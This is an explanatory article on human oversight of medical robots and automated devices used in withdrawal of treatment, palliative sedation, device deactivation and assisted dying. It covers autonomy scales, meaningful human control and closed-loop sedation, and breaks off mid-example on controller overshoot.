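# Human oversight of medical robots and automated devices in end-of-life procedures

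## End-of-life procedures and the machines used in them

Human oversight of medical machines at the end of life means that clinicians authorise a machine to act on a dying patient, monitor it, can stop it and are accountable for what it does. Most of these machines are ordinary hospital equipment, such as ventilators, infusion pumps and implanted heart devices. Software already controls some of what they do, and engineers are making surgical robots more autonomous. No autonomous robot is known to have performed an end-of-life procedure, so much of the evidence about human control comes from surgery, anaesthesia and intensive care, where the aim is usually to keep the patient alive. How far that evidence applies to end-of-life care depends on what each procedure involves and how much the machine does without a person's command.

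### The four procedures

Four things count as end-of-life procedures: withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment, palliative sedation, deactivation of an implanted device and, where it is legal, assisted dying.

Withdrawal means stopping a treatment that the patient would probably die soon without. In intensive care that is often a ventilator, a machine that pushes air into the lungs through a mask or a tube in the windpipe. Staff treat breathlessness and distress beforehand, then either reduce the machine's support in steps or take the tube out at once. The patient may die within minutes or after days, and some patients keep breathing longer than anyone predicted. Many ventilators sense the patient's own effort and adapt each breath to it. They also sound an alarm when breathing falls below a limit that a clinician has set, as staff expect it to during a withdrawal.

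Palliative sedation lowers a dying patient's consciousness to relieve symptoms that nothing else relieves, such as severe agitation. The usual machine is a syringe pump, which uses a motor to press a syringe's plunger at a fixed rate and is small enough to use at home. A doctor or nurse sets the rate, checks the patient's face, breathing and movements, and changes the rate if the distress persists. The pump sounds an alarm if the line is blocked or the syringe is empty, but it has no sensor on the patient.

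An implanted defibrillator sits under the skin of the chest and monitors the heart's rhythm through a wire. When it detects a dangerous rhythm, it delivers a shock without anyone's intervention. The shock can save a patient who has years to live, but in the last days of life it can cause pain, sometimes more than once, to a conscious person whose heart is failing anyway. Clinicians can deactivate the shock function by reprogramming the device from outside the body. Many of these devices also pace a slow heart, and clinicians decide about pacing separately because a patient who depends on it may die soon after it stops.

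Assisted dying is a lawful death at the patient's request, by a substance that the patient or a clinician administers. It often involves no machine. But some laws require the patient to perform the final act, and some patients cannot move their hands. These patients can use a patient-activated infusion device. A clinician prepares the device, and the infusion starts only when the patient gives a signal, which need not be a hand movement. An eye-controlled device of this kind entered Italian public health care in 2026.

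### Withdrawing treatment, relieving symptoms, ending life

The common legal and ethical view distinguishes these procedures by what causes the death and what the clinician intends. On this view, a patient who dies after staff withdraw a ventilator dies of the illness, which the machine had been holding off. A patient with capacity, meaning the ability to understand and weigh the decision, may refuse to continue a treatment just as they may refuse to start it. The US Supreme Court relied on both cause and intention in *Vacco v. Quill* (1997), when it let New York forbid assisted suicide while allowing patients to refuse life support. Most clinicians class deactivating a defibrillator with withdrawing a ventilator, since both end a treatment.

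Palliative sedation is justified by a different argument, the doctrine of double effect. Under this doctrine, an act with a good aim and a foreseen bad effect can be permissible if the act is not wrong in itself, the person neither intends the bad effect nor uses it to achieve the good one, and the good effect is important enough to justify the risk. A clinician who deepens sedation only as much as needed to relieve distress meets these conditions, even if the patient might die sooner. In assisted dying, death is the intended result, so countries that permit it have special rules on who qualifies and who must agree, while in other countries the same act is a crime.

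Philosophers have criticized the distinction between killing and letting die for decades. James Rachels argued in 1975 that the two do not differ morally in themselves. He compared a man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance with a man who arrives meaning to do the same, finds the child already drowning, and watches. Both seem equally wicked. Defenders of the distinction reply that neither man had anyone's consent, and that consent is what matters in a hospital. They argue that a patient's refusal removes the doctor's permission to continue treatment, whereas a request to die does not by itself give the doctor permission to kill. The central question is whether refusal and request differ in force, and legislatures have answered it in opposite ways.

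The design of a machine can also affect whether doctors may legally end treatment. Israel's Dying Patient Act of 2005 forbids doctors to interrupt continuous treatment such as ventilation but lets them decline to renew treatment that comes in cycles. Its drafters proposed timers that would divide ventilation into cycles, each needing renewal. Doctors could then legally let ventilation end, even though the patient's condition would be the same as on a continuous ventilator.

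A motor that presses a syringe plunger works the same way whether the syringe holds a sedative or a lethal substance. The type of procedure depends on what was ordered and why, which makes records unusually important. A series of small increases in sedation, each with a symptom noted beside it, is evidence that the clinician intended to relieve symptoms.

### Levels of autonomy

A machine's autonomy is separate from the procedure's purpose. The best-developed scales for measuring autonomy come from surgery. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed six levels in *Medical robotics*, borrowing the idea from self-driving cars.

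| Level | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Follows the user's command | A tele-operated robot, even one that scales down the surgeon's movements |
| 1, robot assistance | Guides or supports while a person keeps continuous control | A robot that keeps the instrument within set boundaries |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out a specific task that a person starts | The surgeon shows where a row of stitches should go; the robot sews and the surgeon monitors |
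| 3, conditional autonomy | Generates strategies, from which a person selects or approves one | A powered leg prosthesis that detects the wearer's wish to move and adjusts |
| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" operating under a senior surgeon |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs an entire operation with no person needed | A robot capable of everything a general surgeon does |

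The step from level 1 to level 2 matters most for oversight. Up to level 1, the surgeon controls the robot continuously, so it stops when the surgeon stops moving. From level 2, control is discrete, meaning that a person gives an order and the machine carries it out unless someone deliberately intervenes. At level 3, the machine can work without close oversight once someone has approved the plan.

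Most surgical robots cleared for sale in the US are near the bottom of the autonomy scale. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) screened 37,981 records from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices for sale, and identified 49 surgical robots cleared between 2015 and 2023. It placed 42 of them (86%) at level 1, four at level 2 and three at level 3. The level 3 robots plan and carry out bone milling, prostate biopsy and hair follicle harvesting. Only 19 of the 49 had clinical testing data with their clearance. The Hamlyn Symposium's *The role and risks of AI in the future of surgical robotics*, by the organisers of a surgical-robotics meeting, repeated the 86% figure and asked whether an autonomous surgical model in clinics was a realistic goal even for the 2030s. The figure covers US clearances up to the end of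 2023, though, not the machines in use today.

A robot's autonomy level also depends on which scale is used. Lee and colleagues start their scale at level 1, where they place the surgeon-controlled robots that Yang and colleagues would place at level 0. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* accordingly describes most commercial systems as level 0. The disagreement is more serious at higher levels. *Surgery 4.0*, an article on operating-room technology, rates robotic bone milling at level 4 because the robot removes bone by itself while the surgeon supervises. Lee and colleagues rate it at level 3 because the surgeon must first approve the robot's plan. Their rating is closer to the original definition of level 4, which involves making medical decisions, because a robot that mills along an approved plan does not make them.

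Writers on automation often use a shorter set of terms. A human is in the loop if the machine waits for a person's approval before each consequential action, on the loop if the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, and out of the loop if nobody can intervene before the action takes effect. These terms are also used loosely. *Surgery 4.0* describes only level 5 as having no human in the loop, so a surgeon who only supervises still counts as in the loop. The stricter usage is better for dying patients, because approving an action and watching it happen are very different safeguards when the action may be irreversible.

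Yang and colleagues wrote their levels of autonomy for robots, so placing a pump on the scale takes some inference. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains that IEC/TR 60601-4-1, an international technical report on medical electrical equipment, divides autonomy into four functions: generating an option, selecting it, executing it and monitoring it. With a syringe pump, staff generate and select the rate, and the pump executes it. The pump monitors its own line, while staff monitor the patient. This is level 0 in substance. However, the pump runs for hours on a single order, which is the discrete control of level 2, so a machine with almost no autonomy can still spend most of its working time unattended.

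A closed-loop sedation system measures a sign of the patient's consciousness and adjusts the infusion to hold a target that a clinician has set. A person starts the task, but the system generates, selects and executes every rate change itself, so it belongs at level 2 with a human on the loop. Surgical robots range from level 0 to level 3.

The implanted defibrillator fits poorly on the scale of autonomy levels. A clinician programmes its thresholds months or years ahead, but no one approves or monitors the shock when it happens. Judged by who decides to act, this long-established device has more autonomy than a modern surgical robot whose every movement follows a surgeon's hand. The patient-activated infusion device has hardly any autonomy, since it gives one response to one command from the patient, yet it has the gravest effect of all these devices. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that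 levels of autonomy do not fully classify risk, because risk depends on the procedure.

A single autonomy rating for a whole procedure can mislead. *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance* notes that researchers increasingly rate autonomy task by task. Palliative sedation, for example, includes deciding to begin, setting the depth of sedation, adjusting the infusion rate and judging comfort. A hospital could automate the rate adjustment and leave the other tasks entirely to staff.

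### The research frontier

Experimental robots have gone further than the cleared ones. Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, reports that a robot has completed a complex surgical procedure on experimental tissue, but surgeons still control operations in hospitals. The evidence from live animals is thinner and older. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* calls the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot the most advanced preclinical example. It joined sections of bowel by keyhole surgery in four pigs, and placed and spaced its stitches more consistently than expert surgeons did. This shows that a robot can do the stitching, but four animals in a controlled setting are not enough to establish how often it would fail.

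ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) drew attention to a new kind of operating machine, but a humanoid robot is not necessarily autonomous, since a surgeon can steer it remotely like any other robot. Level 5 autonomy, which Yang and colleagues called science fiction in 2017, remains out of reach according to *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*. The levels below it are receiving funding. Wachs (2026), in *Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine*, describes a programme at ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency for high-risk projects, that aims to speed the development of autonomous surgical robots.

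Progress in robotic surgery has limited relevance to end-of-life procedures. Surgery is hard to automate partly because tissue moves and bleeds. Turning down a ventilator or starting a pump takes almost no dexterity, and a simple machine could do either today. The hard part is judging whether the patient is comfortable and whether the time is right, and better robotic suturing does not help with that judgment.

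### Robots in palliative care

Few robots of any kind have been used in palliative care, which relieves the suffering of people with serious illness. Nwosu, Sturgeon and colleagues (2019), in *Robotic technology for palliative and supportive care*, found so little published work that they imagined possible uses instead. They discussed these at a public debate, a computer science seminar and a palliative care conference, and then at a round table of 15 people, five of them lay. The uses were mostly assistive or social: lifting, cleaning, help with eating and drinking, companionship, and reminders about medicines. Participants worried about cost, unequal access and the loss of human contact. Nwosu, Sturgeon and colleagues also asked whether a robot should always follow its operator's instructions when the intended action is unlawful or harmful, giving euthanasia as one example, and added that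 a robot that disobeys may lose the operator's trust. They called for more thought about the continued use of a robot once a patient has lost capacity.

The analysis by Nwosu and colleagues is useful as history but offers little evidence, and it drew no conclusion about whether any robot works in palliative care. Software has since arrived faster than machinery. *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities of AI in End-of-Life Palliative Care* (García Abejas, Geraldes Santos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 studies from 2020 to January 2025, many of them on predicting death or the need for palliative care, tracking symptoms and supporting communication. These tools give clinicians information and leave any action to people. Even so, the review found few established real-world examples.

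*Relational autonomy with robots* (Vallès-Peris, Barrué and Alenyà, 2026) describes a robot that fed yogurt to patients in a palliative care hospital in Barcelona. The study observed nine patients aged 52 to 86, all with severe difficulty moving the upper body, over 45 snacks. Engineers had modified a commercial feeding arm and built three versions. In the simplest, the patient pressed a button for each stage of the spoon's movement. In another, a camera tracked the patient's face, and the arm fetched food when the patient looked at it and offered the spoon when the mouth opened. The most elaborate version added speech and gestures. Two safeguards worked without anyone's command. A magnet held the spoon so that it would come off in a collision, and a monitor stopped the arm if its force passed a limit.

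The robot reliably moved yogurt from plate to mouth, and no patient coughed, vomited or inhaled food. Meals did not differ noticeably between the three versions. The robot did not save labour. A roboticist, a nurse and a health assistant attended each meal. Calibration took about 20 minutes and sometimes 45, and patients then took at least ten minutes to eat half to three-quarters of a pot of yogurt. Patients had little say in the arrangements. One asked for custard but was given low-fat yogurt because custard slid off the spoon.

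The patients were nevertheless very positive, and said that the robot supported their autonomy. Some of this surely came from having company, as when a hospital director visited a man during his snack who usually spent the day alone. Vallès-Peris and colleagues include this in their argument. They say that for someone who depends on others for everything, autonomy comes from a working network of people and devices, and that patients judged the robot as part of that network. The idea is plausible, and it matters for oversight because it means that adding a machine also changes what the people around the bed do. But each patient used the robot for only five days, while it was still a novelty. The team also excluded people with dementia, delirium or a low level of consciousness, and anyone in the last days of life, so the study has no findings on the patients who undergo most end-of-life procedures.

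### What is different about a dying patient

In surgery, the supervising clinician can usually assume that mistakes will be noticed, that someone can repair them, and that the patient will be able to complain later. These assumptions are less reliable when the patient is dying, to a degree that varies by procedure.

Staff can often reduce a sedative so that the patient wakes, or turn a defibrillator's shocks back on, and for a time they can put a patient back on a ventilator. But every procedure has a point after which stopping can no longer prevent the outcome, and in assisted dying it may come soon after the start. Safeguards that depend on someone noticing a problem and reacting are of little use after that.

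The patient may also lose the capacity to object or withdraw consent, and deep palliative sedation itself removes that capacity. General anaesthesia does the same for a few hours, but surgical patients can report pain or awareness after they wake. Dying patients under light or intermittent sedation may also be able to do so, but those kept deeply sedated until death cannot. In those cases, hospitals lose a source of information that reveals errors elsewhere in medicine. If a patient was under-sedated but unable to move or speak, the record might not show it.

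Intensive care machines keep blood pressure, oxygen and breathing within normal limits and sound alarms when they stray. In a dying patient these changes are expected, and a controller that kept the values normal would work against the plan of care. The goal is comfort, which is much harder to measure. Staff in the field are also wary of relying on measurements. In *Implementation of a digital distress detection system in palliative care*, a physician described the right attitude as "high touch, low tech", with no additional monitoring, although the team was generally open to devices that improved patients' well-being. Home-care workers in *Implementing welfare technology in palliative homecare for patients with cancer* described moving away from objective measures and towards the patient's own priorities. Before a closed-loop system can be used to hold a target for such patients, someone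 has to show that the target tracks their distress.

Finally, there may be no qualified person present to supervise the device. Every level of the surgical scale below the top assumes that one is within reach, such as the surgeon who watches a bone-milling robot's cutting tool. *Evaluation of Hospice@Home for Home-Based Palliative Care* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that timely palliative care remains limited for home hospice patients, particularly in rural areas. A syringe pump running overnight in a farmhouse may have only a sleeping relative beside it and a nurse an hour's drive away.

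## What makes human control meaningful

A relative asleep beside a syringe pump does not control it, even if the stop button is within reach. A nurse who is awake but has never learned what the pump can detect has only somewhat more control. Both lack what writers on automation call meaningful human control, in which a machine's behaviour follows the relevant human reasons and can be traced to a person able to answer for it.

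### From weapons to medicine

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Article 36, a British campaign organisation, argued in 2013 that putting a person somewhere in a weapon's control loop does not guarantee control. Its example was an operator who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on and knows nothing else about the attack. Governments began discussing these weapons in 2014 under the UN's Convention on Conventional Weapons, and a growing number accepted that people should keep meaningful control, but they found it harder to agree on what that meant.

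Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems*, derive what "meaningful human control" requires from objections to autonomous weapons. Robots may be unable to apply the laws of war, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. If a robot does something that would be a war crime if a person did it, there may be no one with the guilty intention that criminal law requires. Some critics add that killing by machine violates human dignity, because the target cannot appeal to anyone's shared humanity. Meaningful control should therefore keep the weapon's use lawful, leave someone responsible for harm, and reserve decisions about people's rights for moral agents.

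The same worry about responsibility soon appeared in medicine. *When Doctors and AI Interact* treats meaningful human control as a standard that keeps responsibility "tethered to humans" when software contributes to a clinical decision. But medicine differs from war in ways that affect how control should work. In *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023) note that failing to act often has severe consequences for a patient, so a machine that stops whenever staff are unsure is not necessarily safe. They also stress that individual preferences are fundamental in medicine. Two dying patients with the same symptoms may want different depths of sedation, in which case a machine that treats them identically would be wrong for at least one of them.

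### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave the idea a philosophical basis. It starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia who cannot step outside to help an injured stranger sees the reason to help but cannot act on it. A victim of brainwashing acts on reasons that are someone else's. The paper treats a machine as part of the process by which people act and turns the two requirements into conditions called tracking and tracing.

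Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts in its environment. A good record is not enough, because the system must also be one that would respond correctly if those reasons or facts were different. For example, one program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and made no mistakes, but it did so by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

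A system can also stop meeting this condition without malfunctioning. An implanted defibrillator still delivers shocks after a dying patient has stopped wanting resuscitation, because it cannot detect that the relevant human reasons have changed.

Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The name comes from a common judgement about drunk drivers. A driver may be too drunk to control the car at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. A person can therefore be in control without being nearby, and a doctor who sets up a pump in the afternoon can be morally responsible for what it does at midnight.

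This condition can fail even when nobody means harm and the machine's limits are known. In the military example, programmers know what the weapon cannot do but feel no responsibility for its use, because they assume that commanders will use it sensibly. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have too little training. As a result, no one person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. New liability rules alone would not fix this, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count training as part of control. They also argue that users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make that check feasible.

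A person can meet both conditions and still act wrongly. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack meets them, because the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander can answer for it. So would a doctor who deliberately oversedated a patient. Meaningful control makes it possible to attribute such acts to someone, but other safeguards are needed to prevent them.

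### The surgeon's duties at each level of autonomy

*Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to surgery, using the six-level autonomy scale of Yang and colleagues. In the paper's account, control is meaningful only if the surgeon has enough time and information to form a judgement and act on it. The paper sets aside levels 4 and 5 as speculative and works out what the surgeon has to do at the lower levels.

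At level 0, the surgeon performs every task, from analysing the data and planning the operation to making each movement. The surgeon's only task in overseeing the robot is to notice whether its scaling and tremor filtering bring the instrument closer to the intended movement.

A level 1 robot can work against the surgeon's intention by resisting when an instrument nears a forbidden region or by guiding the instrument along a set path. The surgeon must therefore be able to override the correction and have time to decide whether to do so. This is easier when surgeons drew the boundary themselves, because they know where it lies. They have to check the boundary more often if software learned it from data, because learned boundaries carry statistical uncertainty.

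At level 2 the surgeon watches the robot with hands off the controls, ready to intervene. Two robots at this level can need very different amounts of supervision, depending on the tissue they work on. Ficuciello and colleagues compare ROBODOC, which mills the thigh bone to receive a hip implant, with the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, which stitches bowel. They place ROBODOC at level 2, although Lee and colleagues put robotic bone milling at level 3. Bone is rigid, so a robot can measure it precisely and predict where it will be. Bowel shifts with breathing and blood flow and changes shape during the operation, so the surgeon supervising the stitching robot has to look more often and judge whether the robot has adapted properly to each unexpected movement.

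At level 3, the surgeon must choose among the robot's plans or approve one. CyberKnife, which treats tumours with focused radiation, generates a plan that the surgeon must review. Approval counts as control only if the surgeon understands the reasons for the plan, can compare it with alternatives and has time to decide. Complicated plans make this harder, and it could become harder still if robots begin to learn from other robots' plans instead of surgeons' plans. Ficuciello and colleagues suggest that future robots may have to explain their proposals.

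These duties can conflict with the patient's interests. Automation would be especially valuable for joining tiny blood vessels, because few surgeons can do it. But if only those few can tell when the robot is going wrong, the less experienced surgeons it was meant to help cannot supervise it. A robot might also one day control severe internal bleeding faster than a surgeon could approve its plan. For such cases, Ficuciello and colleagues raise the possibility of "restricted unconditional autonomy", in which the robot plans and performs a narrow task and no surgeon can block it. No robot had this power when they wrote.

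The later chapter by Ficuciello, Hamedani and Tamburrini (2024), in *Meaningful human control of increasingly autonomous robots for surgery*, proposes adjusting human control to the robot's action, its environment, and the skills and technologies it uses. In end-of-life care, this approach is more useful than a single autonomy level. The action may be simple, such as changing an infusion rate, but the environment is hard to predict, as it is when a robot operates on bowel rather than bone. Organs are failing, a rate that kept the patient comfortable yesterday may not do so today, and a weakening patient shows distress less clearly. A technically simple machine may therefore need closer supervision at the end of life than its autonomy level suggests.

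### Override rules and control over health AI

In *The Bot is Up!*, Jones and Bramstedt (2026) propose a stricter standard. Their HOT-Bot framework (humane, oversight, transparency) requires that the surgeon can override or stop the robot at all times. The product's label must state that a human has to be in the loop, surgeons should tell patients about the AI, and ultimate accountability stays with the surgeon. Jones and Bramstedt argue from the precautionary principle (roughly, "better safe than sorry") and from two invented cases. In one, networked robots deliberately cut the blood vessels of hernia patients around the world. In the other, a robot misses a treatable cancer beside the operating site while the surgeon is out of the loop. The second case is more instructive because a stop button would not have helped, since nobody was watching and so nobody had a reason to press it.

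HOT-Bot leaves no room for restricted unconditional autonomy. It also concentrates accountability on one person, whereas any informed person in the chain of design and use can satisfy tracing. A single accountable surgeon is simpler for patients, who know whom to ask, but the surgeon might have to answer for a defect that only the manufacturer could have understood. The framework's most practical suggestion is that a robot should inform the surgeon when it is uncertain. This works only for uncertainty the robot can detect, and a pump with no sensor for facial expression cannot report a patient's grimace. Jones and Bramstedt describe HOT-Bot as an ethical scaffold, not a set of engineering solutions, so it does not specify how quickly an override must work. Bramstedt is an employee and shareholder of the healthcare company Roche, and Jones is a paid member of its ethics advisory group.

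Research on health AI often uses the term "meaningful human control" but seldom defines it. Hille and colleagues searched the literature up to September 2021 and found 42 relevant records, 28 of which had only one or two paragraphs on the subject. Of the 168 passages they analysed, 124 gave no purpose for the control and 146 left unclear when it should take place. Clinicians were named as the people in control 25 times and patients five times. The researchers concluded that health care had no robust concept of meaningful human control yet, and proposed dividing the work into enabling control, exercising it and evaluating it. With a sedation pump, the manufacturer and the hospital would enable control, bedside staff would exercise it, and someone would review the record afterwards.

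Jones and Bramstedt put the power to stop the machine at the centre of control. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, emphasise clinical judgement instead. They argue that an algorithm can estimate which treatment is likely to work, but deciding what should be done for a particular patient also involves that patient's values. They set five requirements: clinical judgement comes first, nobody forces clinicians to automate, AI outputs are traceable and explainable, patients know that AI is involved, and clinicians keep their authority. They also hold that a clinician is failing professionally if they refuse, without justification, to use a tool that evidence shows reduces errors. Their analysis is mainly about advisory software, whose advice a clinician can reject before anything happens, whereas a closed-loop pump changes the infusion before anyone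 reviews the decision.

### A sedation pump and a grimace

A hypothetical case shows how the two conditions work at the bedside. A doctor orders palliative sedation for a man whose agitation nothing else has relieved. A sensor on his forehead converts the electrical activity of his brain into a number, and a pump adjusts the infusion to keep that number within a range the doctor has set. At two in the morning, the man is grimacing and pulls his arm away when anyone touches it, but the pump does not respond because the number is still in range. The grimace is a good reason to examine him, though it does not prove that he is suffering.

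The pump is working exactly as specified, but it fails tracking because it responds to a number that only correlates with the man's comfort, as the snow did with the wolves. The sedation was meant to relieve his distress, and the pump would have behaved the same way if he had been peaceful at the same number.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the relevant reasons to come from people other than the operator, so the doctor's reasons for choosing the pump's range can count. But the doctor chose that range to relieve distress and would presumably change it on seeing the man's face, so keeping to the range is not enough. A camera that recognised grimaces would not solve the problem by itself, because the patient's reasons count too. If he had asked to stay awake enough to talk to his daughter, even if that meant some pain, a pump that deepened sedation at every grimace would also fail.

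Staff can supply the responsiveness that the pump lacks, because the tracking condition applies to the people and the machine together. Suppose a nurse at the bedside has learned that the number can stay in range during distress, has authority to change the target, and knows that she is responsible for the patient's comfort during her shift. She sees him grimace, examines him and adjusts the target. The nurse and pump together now respond to his distress, and the system's behaviour is traceable to her.

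In another version of this case, only the nurse's training is different. She is still there and the stop button still works, but the hospital has taught her to respond to alarms and told her that a reading within range means the patient is comfortable. She therefore takes the grimace for a reflex. She accepts responsibility but doesn't understand the machine's limits. The manufacturer's engineers understand those limits and put a warning in the manual, but they consider the patient's comfort the hospital's responsibility. Unless the doctor knows better than the nurse, tracing fails because no one both understands the machine's limits and accepts responsibility.

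Good training does not rule out this failure either. The nurse may know exactly what the number can miss but believe that the doctor who set the range is responsible for the result. The doctor, equally well informed, may assume that responsibility passed to whoever is on duty, so neither feels responsible for what the machine does. The hospital could easily fix this by naming a supervising clinician for every hour that the pump runs.

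Suppose instead that the man is at home and his daughter is asleep in the next room. A palliative care doctor who knows the pump's limits decided to use it and fully accepts responsibility, so tracing is satisfied. But nobody sees the grimace until morning, so tracking fails all night. The doctor is then responsible for a system that is not under meaningful control.

Pressing the stop button was not the obvious remedy in any of these versions. The man needed an examination and probably a different target, and stopping the infusion could have let him wake in greater distress. The problem was something the pump failed to do, whereas a stop button is useful for interrupting something a machine should not be doing.

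Better sensors are one way to improve tracking. Another, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest, is to change the environment so that the machine does not meet situations it cannot handle, as when planners give automated cars their own lanes. A hospital could use the pump only for the kinds of patients in whom researchers have shown that the number follows distress, and only on wards where someone examines each patient at set intervals.

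### Is the concept too vague to design from?

Some critics doubt that engineers can put the concept of meaningful human control into practice. Calvert (2025) collects their objections in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*. The weapons researchers Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre objected that people kept using the phrase without an agreed meaning or a clear way to apply it, and Merel Ekelhof argued that abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore the setting where people must apply them. Judging by the counts from Hille and colleagues, this criticism seems fair for health care. Tracking also depends on a judgement about which reasons are relevant, so two people can accept the definition and still disagree about whether a given pump satisfies it.

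Part of the confusion comes from calling for control without saying what it is for. Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, identifies five common purposes and argues that they lead to different institutional designs. For example, a hospital concerned only with safety might reasonably reduce human involvement if trials showed that the sedation pump oversedated fewer patients than nurses did. If the aim is to have someone answerable, the hospital needs a named clinician however well the pump performs. A concern for dignity might justify keeping a person at the bedside even if that person rarely intervened.

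The engineer Missy Cummings has proposed "meaningful human certification" as an alternative. People make mistakes when they work with automation, and machines outperform them at some tasks, so she would have the machines tested and certified for those tasks. Calvert replies that certification is already part of meaningful human control, since the certifier is one of the people to whom a system's behaviour can be traced. This is reasonable, but certification needs a standard to test against, and Calvert acknowledges that it is still unclear how well a machine should have to perform. When the task is keeping a dying patient comfortable, it is also uncertain how to measure performance.

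Philosophers have tried to make the concept easier to apply. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, for example, Veluwenkamp (2022) set out to resolve an ambiguity in it. Calvert takes a more practical approach, with nine principles and a general framework for applying them. The framework maps everyone who influences a machine, from its user to its designers, regulators and the wider public, and what each of them can do. Tracing requires knowledgeable people who are able to act. Other principles are to state which tasks belong to the person and which to the machine, build in backups, and use experience to improve design and training. Designers in a particular field then list its legal and ethical constraints, decide where a person must intervene, and check the result with the people concerned.

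In Calvert's illustration of the method, a doctor approves each AI diagnosis before treatment, the system alerts the doctor when its confidence is low, and the rules specify whether the doctor, the hospital or the supplier is responsible. Calvert did not test this arrangement in a trial, and notes that nobody had yet developed an explicit framework for meaningful human control in health care. Research on automated driving has gone further, with a method for scoring how far each person involved can exercise control.

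For the sedation pump, these principles would produce a usable checklist of who set the target, who may change it, how often someone examines the patient, who takes over if the sensor fails, and who reports missed distress to the manufacturer. This largely answers the charge of vagueness for tracing. Calvert concedes that tracking is harder to capture in a framework, because designers must define and validate the relevant human reasons for each system. A hospital can confirm in an afternoon that a nurse has completed her training, but finding out whether a brain signal changes with distress in dying patients takes clinical research that no general framework can replace.

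### Acting in time

A more serious objection is that a system can satisfy both conditions and still give nobody a chance to prevent harm. In assisted dying, for example, a patient might activate an infusion device, which responds as it should, and then change their mind a moment later. The doctor in the room may understand the device and accept responsibility for its use, but cannot help the patient if the point of no return comes before the doctor can react.

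The tracing condition, as worded, is open to this objection because it requires understanding but does not mention time. Those who proposed it evidently wanted more, since they say that a person who lacks the information or options to influence a process does not control it, and that there should always be people able and motivated to prevent unwanted outcomes. Ficuciello and colleagues include sufficient time in the meaning of "meaningful", and Calvert adds the ability to act to the tracing condition. The amended version is better, and designers should use it for any step that cannot be undone. They should also estimate the time needed generously, because people are often slow to react to a machine that has been working well.

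Another reply is that control can come before the action, as the drunk-driver example implies. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argued that a commander who follows NATO's targeting procedures before launching an autonomous weapon keeps sufficient control, even if nobody supervises the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control need not be close to the action in time, but they doubt that following a procedure is enough if the commander does not understand the weapon. By the same reasoning, the less anyone can do after a bedside machine starts, the more the person who authorises it has to establish beforehand, although no prior check can rule out that the patient will later change their mind.

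Ficuciello and colleagues would sometimes accept a loss of control for the sake of speed. That argument can be strong in surgery, but it is much weaker for most end-of-life procedures. A dying patient who suddenly bleeds heavily may need sedation within minutes, but a planned ventilator withdrawal can usually wait while someone checks. In assisted dying, there is rarely a medical reason to hurry once the patient has given the signal, so a designer could add a delay before the infusion starts, during which the patient or the doctor can still cancel. A patient who finds the delay distressing might reasonably object to it, and would then need to know before signalling that it may be impossible to cancel.

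## Automated sedation and ventilation

The pump that kept the grimacing man's brain reading in range was a closed-loop controller. Doctors have tested such controllers on several thousand patients in operating theatres and intensive care units, where the aim was recovery. The controllers often kept readings on target better than staff did. Staying on target helps a dying patient only if the target reflects comfort, which no sensor measures directly.

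### The control loop

A closed loop has the same parts whether it controls an infusion or a ventilator. A sensor takes a reading from the patient, such as the level of oxygen in the blood. Software (the controller) compares the reading with the target that a clinician has set and uses the difference, called the error, to calculate a new setting for the pump or ventilator. The patient's body responds, the sensor takes another reading, and the cycle repeats, sometimes with every breath. An ordinary syringe pump runs in an open loop because it delivers the set rate however the patient responds.

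A common way to calculate the new setting is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) formula:

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

Here $u(t)$ is the controller's output at time $t$, such as an infusion rate, and $e(t)$ is the error, the target minus the reading. $\tau$ stands for each moment from the start up to time $t$. The gains $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$ are constants that set how strongly the output reacts to each term.

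The proportional term, $K_p\,e(t)$, reacts to the present error, so a patient twice as far from the target gets twice the response. With this term alone, sedation would settle short of the target, because the body keeps clearing the drug and the term gives nothing when the error is zero. The integral term corrects this by adding up past errors, which keeps the infusion running. The derivative term reacts to how fast the error is changing and reduces the infusion when the patient is approaching the target quickly. It is also sensitive to noise, so a twitch that disturbs the sensor can change the dose.

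### Why delay causes overshoot

Sedatives take time to work, and a controller that ignores the delay will give too much. Suppose sedation depth starts at 0 (awake) and the target is 10, in arbitrary units. Once a minute, the controller gives a dose equal to half the error, so $K_p$ is 0.5 and the other gains are zero. To keep the arithmetic simple, each unit of drug deepens sedation by one unit and none of it wears off.

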